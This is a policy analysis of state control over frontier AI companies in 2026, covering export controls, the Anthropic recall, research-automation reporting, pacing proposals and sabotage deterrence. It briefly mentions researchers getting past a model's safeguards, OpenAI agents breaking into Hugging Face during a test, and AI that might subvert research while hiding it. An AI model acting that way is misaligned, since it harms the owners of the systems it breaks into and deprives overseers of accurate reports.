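Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a policy research group, predicted in 2024 that the US government would adopt such measures one after another instead of launching Aschenbrenner's Project. They observe that private American companies lead in AI, that advanced AI will affect national security, and that the government puts military and technological superiority first. They conclude that officials will take more control whenever a new security concern arises, using whatever measures are legally and politically feasible at the time. They list thirteen groups of measures, including supervision, staff vetting, limits on customers, security rules and the purchase of shares. They call the cumulative result soft nationalization.

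They think the state would take full ownership only as a last resort. The industry had attracted more than $1 trillion of private money, and the AI laboratories of companies like Google are closely tied to the rest of the business. Ownership would also add little if officials mainly want to keep a model away from China and use it to defend government networks, because they can do both without running the company's consumer products.

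One objection is that officials would probably find a way around the lawyers and shareholders if they came to believe that superintelligence was close. Cheng and Katzke reply that most officials are far from believing this, and that government involvement will probably grow over two to five years, during which lighter measures will either satisfy the government or fail. Their reply is good if AI progress leaves that much time, but much weaker if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now expect if there is no slowdown.

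### What the law allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them first. Presidents have used it for steel during the Korean War and for medical supplies during Covid. The act also lets the president demand information from companies. In 2023 President Biden used it to make developers of powerful models report their safety tests and large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025.

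It is much less clear that the act can force a company to make something new. Commerce Department rules let a supplier refuse an order for an item it doesn't sell, and a version of Claude retrained to drop its refusals might be such an item. The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, adds that officials could not specify the result of retraining precisely enough to order it, and that forcing changes to a model's behaviour might raise constitutional questions. The original act also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

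Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technical information abroad. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without public consultation, by sending it an "is informed" letter. It has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

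Lawyers disagree about whether these rules cover a person who only types questions into a model running on an American server. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department said that remote use of software is not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law was insufficient. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that a control on the model's weights alone would have a stronger legal basis. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so such a control would mostly affect the company's own foreign researchers, including some needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

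The Pentagon can also designate a supplier a supply-chain risk, which lets it drop the supplier from sensitive contracts and tell other contractors not to use its products in that work. Congress created this power for use against suppliers through which an adversary might spy on or sabotage military systems. The government used it against Anthropic, an American company, for insisting on contract terms. Whether the power covers such a case is disputed, and Rozenshtein calls its use against Anthropic "legally dubious".

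Seizure faces two further barriers. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the steel mills without authority from Congress, even in wartime. The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay "just compensation", normally the market price, when it takes private property for public use. Trade secrets can count as property, so secret model weights probably do too. The government seldom has to compensate owners for a rule that only restricts how they use their property, which gives it a financial reason to choose control rather than ownership.

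Jhallard puts the value of leading AI companies in early 2026 at about 25 times their yearly revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annual revenue in July, so buying both at that multiple would cost the government about $2.5 trillion, or 8% of US GDP. The multiple may well have fallen since, but even half that price would be far more than any recent nationalization has cost.

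### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The first major clash of 2026, between Anthropic and the Pentagon, began as a dispute over purchasing terms. Anthropic had put Claude into classified systems and accepted lawful national-security work with two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon did not think a supplier should be able to rule out lawful uses. It threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, ended its agreement with Anthropic and, by March, had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress.

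The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is essential to national defence and the other that it is a danger. The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. According to reports cited by The Cairo Review, the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos model by early June to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

The Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms and bought elsewhere, as an ordinary customer could. It also tried to make Anthropic's refusal to change those terms costly for the rest of the company's business.

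### The executive order and the recall

In April Anthropic announced that Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and gave it only to selected organisations. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, whose text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told officials to do three things within 60 days:

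1. Develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The head of the NSA would use it to decide which ones are "covered frontier models".
2. Design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners.
3. Work with developers to choose those partners.

It added that nothing in this section authorised a mandatory licence for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer declines to join. Three days later a presidential memorandum directed the security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff and to help companies protect their data centres. By then the government had arranged to see and use frontier models but had disclaimed any power to stop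 them.

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing, found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including the company's own employees, could use either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

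The two sides described the danger differently. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

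Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the one working attack in the Amazon report. If that is right, withdrawing Fable did little to limit access to the attack. Anthropic had the most to gain from this result, but its test is specific enough for others to repeat. The test does not rule out the risk that someone might extend the same method to Fable's stronger abilities.

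The legal basis for the letter looked improvised. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the letter relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries but barred foreign nationals of every country. The letter did not specify which military uses the models made possible. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. In July a senior Commerce official told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

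On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on that model. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, while the customer's suit was still pending, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had built a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, a large amount of computing power for government testing and research, and staff to work with its evaluators. This was more access than the executive order could have required.

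### Licensing in practice

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 when this happened. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had asked for the limited release and that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

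Fear of hacking was probably a real motive for the government's action against Anthropic, because the administration's request also delayed OpenAI, with which it was on good terms. Some observers suspected revenge for the Pentagon dispute, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's public delight at the export order encouraged them. A grudge may explain why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request.

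Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In early November, the administration was still refusing to release any information, according to The Information.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system. He reasons that the government sets the standards, decides who gets early access and tells companies when they may release a model, and that every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement when Fable returned supports this argument. He said that his department had worked to "analyze and approve" the model, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic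 Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner listed what outsiders still could not find out, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments. Some outside the left had already reached the same conclusion. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as involuntary licensing in practice.

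The summer's events resembled licensing in that two companies needed the government's consent to sell a finished product. But the arrangement was weaker than a licence, because no statute required anyone to apply and a company that challenged the government in court might have won. It may also be worse for the public than a licence, because an ordinary licensing law has published criteria and a right of appeal. Conner gives the example of an administration that secretly lets one political party use a new model before an election and shuts out the other.

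The framework also has a large gap. It leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and it depends on developers' cooperation, which Washington can't expect from Chinese companies. A customer who worries that Washington might switch off an American model can download a Chinese one, and stricter control over American companies gives customers more reason to do so.

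### The cryptography disclosure

The most recent episode involved no public quarrel. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. According to The Record, the NSA had urged the most sensitive American networks three days before the statement to speed up their move to newer encryption standards. The US government had also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency.

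The government therefore learned of a major security discovery and began to act on it before the public knew. Aschenbrenner thought the state would need this kind of access, which in this case required neither ownership nor a merger. This is weak evidence of state control, though, because researchers who find a security flaw commonly warn whoever has to fix it before they tell anyone else.

### How China steers its companies

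China's government has stronger means of control and less need to seize anything. Developers must register their models with the state, which can also review their security, restrict their data, direct public purchasing and decide who gets computing power from state-backed centres. The ruling party also has channels into private firms. The Cairo Review calls this arrangement "state steering". State-owned enterprises build computing platforms and bring private developers into national projects, but those developers remain privately owned and compete with one another.

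Beijing has reasons not to nationalize its best AI companies, which depend on engineers who could work elsewhere and on the freedom to experiment quickly. A laboratory that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing. The Cairo Review expects outright nationalization only in extreme cases, such as a war over Taiwan, a catastrophic misuse of AI, or an indispensable company that resisted the state's guidance. Even then, officials would probably begin with tighter licensing and direct instructions.

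The article also finds no evidence that China's AI laboratories are deeply involved in military work, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA. This is one analyst's judgement about a secretive system, but it casts some doubt on the belief that the Chinese state and its AI companies are already one. Chinese analysts have come to a similar belief about the United States because of the Anthropic dispute. Each government can cite the other's measures as a reason to tighten its own.

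### Scoring the two predictions

Aschenbrenner and the proponents of soft nationalization both expected Washington to become more involved. They differ on how far it would go.

| Prediction | Record by 5 December 2026 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A shock changes attitudes in Washington | met, after Mythos | 2026 or 2027 |
| The government becomes closely involved in frontier AI | largely met | end of 2028 |
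| The companies merge or form a joint venture | not met | end of 2028 |
| Congress provides trillions of dollars | not met | end of 2028 |
| Researchers move to a secure site | not met | end of 2028 |
| Control grows through separate measures, without ownership | met so far | none |
| The state seizes companies only as a last resort | untested | none |

The first five rows come from Aschenbrenner and the last two from Cheng and Katzke. Aschenbrenner deserves credit for the timing, because he wrote in 2024, when few people in Washington talked this way, and the government's attitude changed within the years he named. The shock was a model's hacking ability. He had mentioned biological weapons and Chinese spies, but only as examples of possible shocks.

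Cheng and Katzke describe the events of 2026 more accurately, but their forecast was harder to get wrong. They set no date, and their thirteen groups of measures range from ordinary regulation to full state management, so almost any government action would match one of them. They were less accurate in expecting control to grow step by step. On 12 June the government went straight to one of its harshest measures, then withdrew it within three weeks. According to the Cairo Review, soft nationalization may continue in this way, through improvised responses to crises more than through laws.

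The record so far can't decide between the two forecasts, because a government on its way to the Project would probably also begin with early access and export controls. Suppose events like those of 2026 had an 80% chance of happening if the Project is coming by 2028, and a 60% chance if it isn't. A forecaster who had given the Project 10% should then move only to about 13%:

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.13

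The evidence would be much stronger if leading companies merged under government direction, or if Congress received a request for a programme costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Either could still happen in the two years left before Aschenbrenner's deadline.

Equity stakes are the most likely next step towards ownership. According to reports cited by the R Street Institute, senior officials have held preliminary talks with OpenAI, Anthropic and others about shares or profit-sharing. A minority stake like the one in Intel would involve the government more than Cheng and Katzke's prediction requires, but far less than the Project would.

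### Whether a seized company would still work

Jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier AI company, argues that a government that took over such a company might destroy what it wanted from it. A steel mill would usually keep making steel after a takeover, but there is no settled method for building a leading model, and much of the knowledge is in the heads of a small number of researchers. Many of them are rich enough to stop working, and California doesn't enforce agreements that forbid them to join a competitor.

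Jhallard imagines how coercion of an AI company might go. The Pentagon first demands an existing model, which is behind the frontier within a quarter. It then gets the latest model, which refuses some military requests. A court forces the company to retrain it, and the staff comply but take twice as long as usual. Three or four senior people leave. Investors begin to worry about politics, and the company struggles to pay for chips it has already ordered. The government rescues it in return for seats on the board, which leaves officials in control of a company that no longer leads the field.

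The story is invented, and each step could go differently, but some evidence supports its premise. Meta hired leading researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still had not caught up with the top American companies when jhallard wrote.

The effect of departures on a company's progress depends on who leaves. If a company lost half its research labour, and labour and experiment compute mattered equally, as in Cotra's calculation, its algorithms would still improve at 71% of the former rate (0.5^0.5). Jhallard put the American lead over China at about seven months. At 71% of the old pace, and with China's pace unchanged, that lead would last another two years (7/0.29 = 24 months). But the formula treats researchers as interchangeable. If the few who know how to make large training runs work were among those who left, the company could stall far sooner. Whoever left,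 rival American companies would overtake it within months unless the government took control of them all.

Automating AI research would make AI companies easier for governments to coerce. A company that relies on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce because any of them can quit. If AI did most of the research under the supervision of fifteen executives, the government would have to manage only those fifteen, and it has long experience of managing defence contractors. Jhallard suggests that a government could wait until staff no longer had leverage from threatening to quit.

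This ties Aschenbrenner's third claim closely to his first. Seizure would be most tempting, and most likely to work, once AI could do the research. But if AI still chose experiments badly, the few people with good research taste would have more leverage than ever. The June order showed this difficulty on a small scale. It locked Anthropic's foreign employees out of the company's newest models, and within two weeks the government had to exempt them from the restriction on Mythos 5. A secure site that admitted only cleared American citizens would face the same problem permanently.

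### The argument over public ownership

Some people ask who should own frontier AI companies, rather than what governments are likely to do. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the state should take them without compensation, which he treats as a matter of sovereignty. He distrusts the executives who control AI and objects that the industry is counting on it to eliminate white-collar jobs. He cites a senior Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and finds it damning that such people keep building it. He thinks that if the companies are exaggerating, they should still lose control, because they are inflating a bubble that threatens the economy.

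Ackerman proposes using the Defense Production Act to take control of the AI companies. The act no longer includes a requisition power, so it doesn't let the president take them, and the Constitution requires payment whatever Congress decides. A reader reminded him that France paid heavily when it nationalized industries in the 1980s. His case for public control could still hold without his method, but the public would have to buy out the people he wants to dispossess. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a partial version, in which the public would own half of each large AI company.

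Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, rejects all of these proposals, including minority stakes. He argues that competition shows which ideas work, whereas a government that owned AI companies would pick firms and technical approaches for political reasons. He also fears for free speech, since officials would have influence over systems that millions of people use for information. He would use broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone to share the wealth or reduce the risks.

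Thierer's objection is strongest against a single state-run laboratory, because researchers disagree about which methods will work and several companies can try different ones at once. It is weaker against a passive public stake that pays dividends but carries no voting rights. Ackerman would find such a stake useless because it would leave the same executives in control.

Some of the favouritism that Thierer fears doesn't depend on ownership. In June 2026, officials who owned no shares in Anthropic or OpenAI decided when the two companies could sell their newest models. Government ownership would add a conflict of interest, because a government with a stake in one developer could raise the value of that stake by delaying a rival's release.

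## Supervising, slowing and negotiating over automated research

A government can influence automated research without owning a company or running a project. It can make companies report how much of their research AI has taken over, test their models, limit their pace, or negotiate limits with other states. Washington tried to exert control with an improvised export order in June 2026, then lifted it within three weeks. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the approach behind the order volatile. The proposals below would replace that approach with rules.

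### What companies would report

GovAI recommends that companies report how far AI has automated their research, how fast their models are improving, how they divide their research spending and whether AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. Auditors working inside the companies would supervise them.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, turn this into fourteen indicators. Some track how much research AI does, and others track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much supervision the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen this gap by producing more code and experiments than people can check, or narrow it, because AI agents leave detailed logs and give researchers time to read them. The table lists some of the indicators and how reluctant the team thinks companies would be to share them.

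| Indicator | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| AI's scores on tests of research skill | low |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up | low |
| How researchers spend their time | low to moderate |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | moderate to high |
| Share of AI's work that turns out to have defects | moderate to high |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | moderate to high |
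| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | high |

The figures companies would share most readily are among the least informative. Test scores can miss what happens in real projects, and developers' own estimates can be wrong. In METR's first trial, developers misjudged whether AI was helping them at all. Records of researchers' time would be more useful, because outsiders lack them when they try to infer Anthropic's uplift from its code.

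The more sensitive figures have weaknesses too. A falling number of researchers would suggest that AI is replacing them, but a company could keep hiring until shortly before full automation, because people may become more valuable while a few tasks still need them. A low count of subversion attempts could mean that AI behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the indicators together. If AI took part in more major decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

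They suggest reporting the most sensitive figures to governments confidentially, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide the most important event, a sharp speedup at one company. If one of four companies quadrupled its pace and the other three didn't change, the average would rise only 1.75-fold, so a government that wants early warning needs figures for each company.

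Redactions can weaken public reports, as they did METR's assessment of Anthropic, where the company removed most of the best evidence. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal law, would let companies make "appropriate redactions" for security and trade secrets. In a commentary of the same name for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that these categories could cover almost anything. The yearly audit that OpenAI proposes would not help, because it would test whether a company follows its own rules, not whether its report is complete. Khan suggests that companies also file an unredacted version with a regulator in confidence. The regulator could then check the claims if it employed people able to interpret the evidence, which even Anthropic's own researchers found hard.

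### Who can stop a release

OpenAI and Anthropic published their proposals for federal law eight days apart in June 2026. Both proposals would require testing of the most capable models, but they differ on what should happen when a model does badly.

Under OpenAI's plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, would test a model before its public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block the release. The company would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

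Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would make developers accountable to the government for test results. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the plan with how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. The government could block or reverse a release on four grounds: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that would speed up the other three.

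| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI | a government agency or licensed private testers |
| Can the government block a release? | no | yes, on four grounds |
| State laws on the same risks | federal law would replace them | states could mostly go further |

The last row for Anthropic comes from Amodei's later statements, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that Anthropic's plan includes fines tied to global revenue.

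OpenAI's version relies on publicity and lawsuits to make a company act on bad results. It also depends on a well-staffed CAISI, since an agency that can't keep up with new releases would rarely finish testing before its deadline. Khan also warns that Congress could cancel state laws at once, while the tests meant to replace them might take years to develop.

Anthropic's version gives officials a power they could abuse. But the US government already held back two companies' models in 2026 without publishing any criteria, so a law that states the grounds for doing so and protects against favouritism might restrain officials as much as it empowers them.

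A more basic weakness of both plans is that they act at release, which is the wrong time to supervise automated research. A company could keep its best model to itself and use it to build the next one. Blocking the model's sale would protect the public from misuse but wouldn't slow this feedback loop, and could even free up chips for more research.

OpenAI partly covers this by asking for periodic outside assessments of internal models and of progress towards recursive self-improvement. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure that progress. By November Amodei had gone further and proposed letting the government also block internal training and use. Lifland (2026) supports this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, though he expects disputed judgement calls because the science of assessing these risks is so immature.

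### Why a six-week delay buys so little

Calls to slow down grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees of several AI companies signed a petition asking governments to help develop ways of "pacing the frontier". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes this to mean controlling when AI above a given level is developed in a given country.

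In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. In November, Amodei rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but announced that Anthropic had on its own put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment.

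The AI Futures Project estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which it thinks is slightly too low. The figure is so small because Anthropic's research continues. Its staff and agents keep improving the algorithms, and the delayed training run can use whatever they find. The company loses only the extra help that the new model would have given during those six weeks. Roughly:

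days lost = length of delay × (1 − pace with the old model / pace with the new model)

If the new model would make research 6% faster, a 42-day delay sets research back by 42 × (1 − 1/1.06), or 2.4 days. If it would make research 50% faster, the setback is 14 days. The group's simulation is more complicated, but this is the main mechanism. A small estimate therefore depends on each new model being only a modest step. It also leaves out the value of six weeks' work on security, which was the main reason for the delay.

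Amodei's other measure would target the feedback loop directly by having companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) put both into the AI Futures Project's model, as Lifland had done. The table gives Lifland's median delays for the first two milestones and Gould and Bostock's results for the third.

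| Wait for every new model | Superhuman AI researcher | TED-AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The two analyses agree, but they use the same model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. A wait achieves more than a one-off delay because it applies to every AI model and matters more as research speeds up. A 60-day wait holds back progress that would have taken four months at a company's old pace if the company is now moving twice as fast, and twenty months if it is moving ten times as fast.

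Even so, neither version comes close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing would gain. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. He imagines six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add up to twelve weeks if each one delayed everything for its full length.

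Lifland would rather cap the chips that companies can use for AI research. If AI did all the research, its labour and its experiments would both run on those chips. Under Cotra's function, halving the chips would then halve the pace of algorithmic progress for as long as the cap lasted.

Even if the leading company stopped completely, the frontier would stand still only until the next company caught up. Amodei writes, in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A halt by every American company would therefore gain about a year at most if Chinese companies kept their pace. They might slow down somewhat, since much of their progress comes from American models, according to the House Homeland Security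 Committee. But the AI Futures Project believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that slowdowns have to be predictable and verifiable across all frontier AI companies. A common limit would also suit whichever company is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the race to slow, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

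### The antitrust problem

The companies could slow down together, but competitors who agree to limit what they produce risk breaking antitrust law. Altman and Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's September essay. Within a week, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported.

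The plaintiffs may struggle to prove their case, because praising the same idea in public is not in itself an agreement. The suit could still discourage companies from discussing the details of a slowdown, such as which training runs to postpone and how to check that everyone has done so. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, but Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

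In its June proposal, OpenAI asks for legal certainty so that companies can share threat intelligence, testing methods and lessons from incidents. Its examples don't include a common speed limit, which would be much harder to defend as ordinary cooperation. A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid most of this difficulty, because the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

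### A deal between states

Governments took some small steps in 2026, but none of them limits how fast anyone may develop AI. After a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. According to Amodei, it also backed evaluators inside AI companies in its Accord on Super Intelligence. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States and China did not sign. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework within a year.

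Anthropic has suggested a stronger arrangement, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that the company wants to slow down. Whatever its motives, Anthropic is right that the leading laboratories would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. In a summary of one proposed pause from Fudan University in Shanghai, laboratories in several countries would similarly have to stop together, subject to verification.

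The most detailed plan is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, whose main scenario is called Plan A. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, so each country can see what the others are doing, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The countries also deliberately set up "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the others' AI chips. The group recommends the deal but does not expect it to happen. It does predict how events would unfold after such a deal.

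Plan A would do almost the reverse of Aschenbrenner's Project, which would keep research secret to preserve one country's lead. It would make research open so that nobody has a lead worth fighting over. This would make cheating easier to detect in known laboratories, but it would also help a hidden laboratory, which could use every published improvement. If the deal slowed algorithmic progress to a doubling of efficiency each year, a model that needed a giant cluster in 2029 would need about a two-thousandth of the computation by 2040 (2¹¹ = 2,048), so inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites.

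A reasonable defense of the plan is that the open companies would be improving too, so a hidden laboratory with a few chips would probably stay behind them. This is convincing if a country needs the best AI to gain a decisive advantage, but less so if AI of a fixed ability is enough to do enormous harm, for example by designing a biological weapon.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher approach in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025). They argue that no great power would let a rival gain control of superintelligence, and that each can prevent it by disabling the rival's project. A state might begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and bomb the data centres if those attacks failed. In their view, no state gains by racing if all of them expect sabotage. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured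 destruction, and think it partly describes the current situation.

The threat deters only if rivals can detect a dangerous project in time, can stop it, and can do so without starting a war. Harris and Harris offer some support for the first two conditions, since they think a superintelligence cluster would be impossible to hide and a data centre would be cheap to disable. But satellite images can show a data centre without showing whether its chips are serving customers or running automated researchers. Even METR, with eleven weeks of access to Anthropic, could only roughly estimate the company's acceleration, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less.

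Poor visibility makes false alarms likely. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has begun an intelligence explosion, and that warning signs appear in 90% of real cases and 5% of harmless ones. If the signs appear, the chance that the danger is real is:

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.49

A state that attacked after every warning would be wrong about half the time, and its target might have nuclear weapons. Waiting for better evidence is also dangerous if a month of automated research produces as much progress as ten months of ordinary research.

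Sabotage might not work for long either. A company can copy its model's weights to another site, and a state that has lost one cluster has good reason to hide or defend the next. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres far from cities. GovAI also wants governments to clarify how deterrence would apply to an intelligence explosion. Such measures reduce the chance of an accidental war, but the states would still have to agree on what counts as a bid for superintelligence, and for that they would need many of the indicators a treaty would need.

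### Thirteen months or nine years

If AI automates research by the end of 2027, there are about thirteen months left to prepare. Companies could start reporting within weeks, because they already keep records of their staff and computing. They could also adopt waiting periods without a new law. A two-month delay would matter because so much else would have to happen within a year.

A law on testing would probably arrive too late to work as designed. The next Congress starts in January 2027, and CAISI would then have to hire staff and develop tests for abilities that nobody can yet measure well. Under OpenAI's plan, companies would probably release most models when the deadline passed, while under Anthropic's, officials could block a model but would have little evidence for deciding whether to do so.

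A treaty looks even less likely. The United States and the Soviet Union took six years, from 1981 to 1987, to negotiate their treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Plan A's 2029 deal would also come after the event, though Plan A advocates a much earlier one. Sabotage needs no one's consent, so it would be available in 2027, when states would have had the least time to agree on limits.

If automation comes in 2035, reporting benefits the most from the extra time. Nine years of figures would show what normal progress looks like, so governments could recognise a departure from it. Testing agencies could learn from their mistakes, and negotiators would have time to agree a treaty and develop the equipment to verify it. A six-week delay in 2026 would make no noticeable difference. A waiting period could still gain months if it was in force when the feedback loop began to accelerate, but companies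 that had kept to it since 2026 would have had nine years of slower research and a strong reason to lobby against it.

Rules based on computing power would become less effective over those nine years. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's framework covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If algorithms improve 2.7-fold a year (the lower of the two rates used earlier for Claude), a model just under that limit in 2035 could match one that would take about 8 × 10²⁸ operations to train today. That is about fifty times the computation that Nesov expects Anthropic's January 2027 training run to use. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring many more developers under the rules, including universities and small firms. The same trend would weaken both a treaty based on counting chips and the threat to destroy them, because a state could do dangerous research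 with fewer chips, in buildings that nobody was watching.
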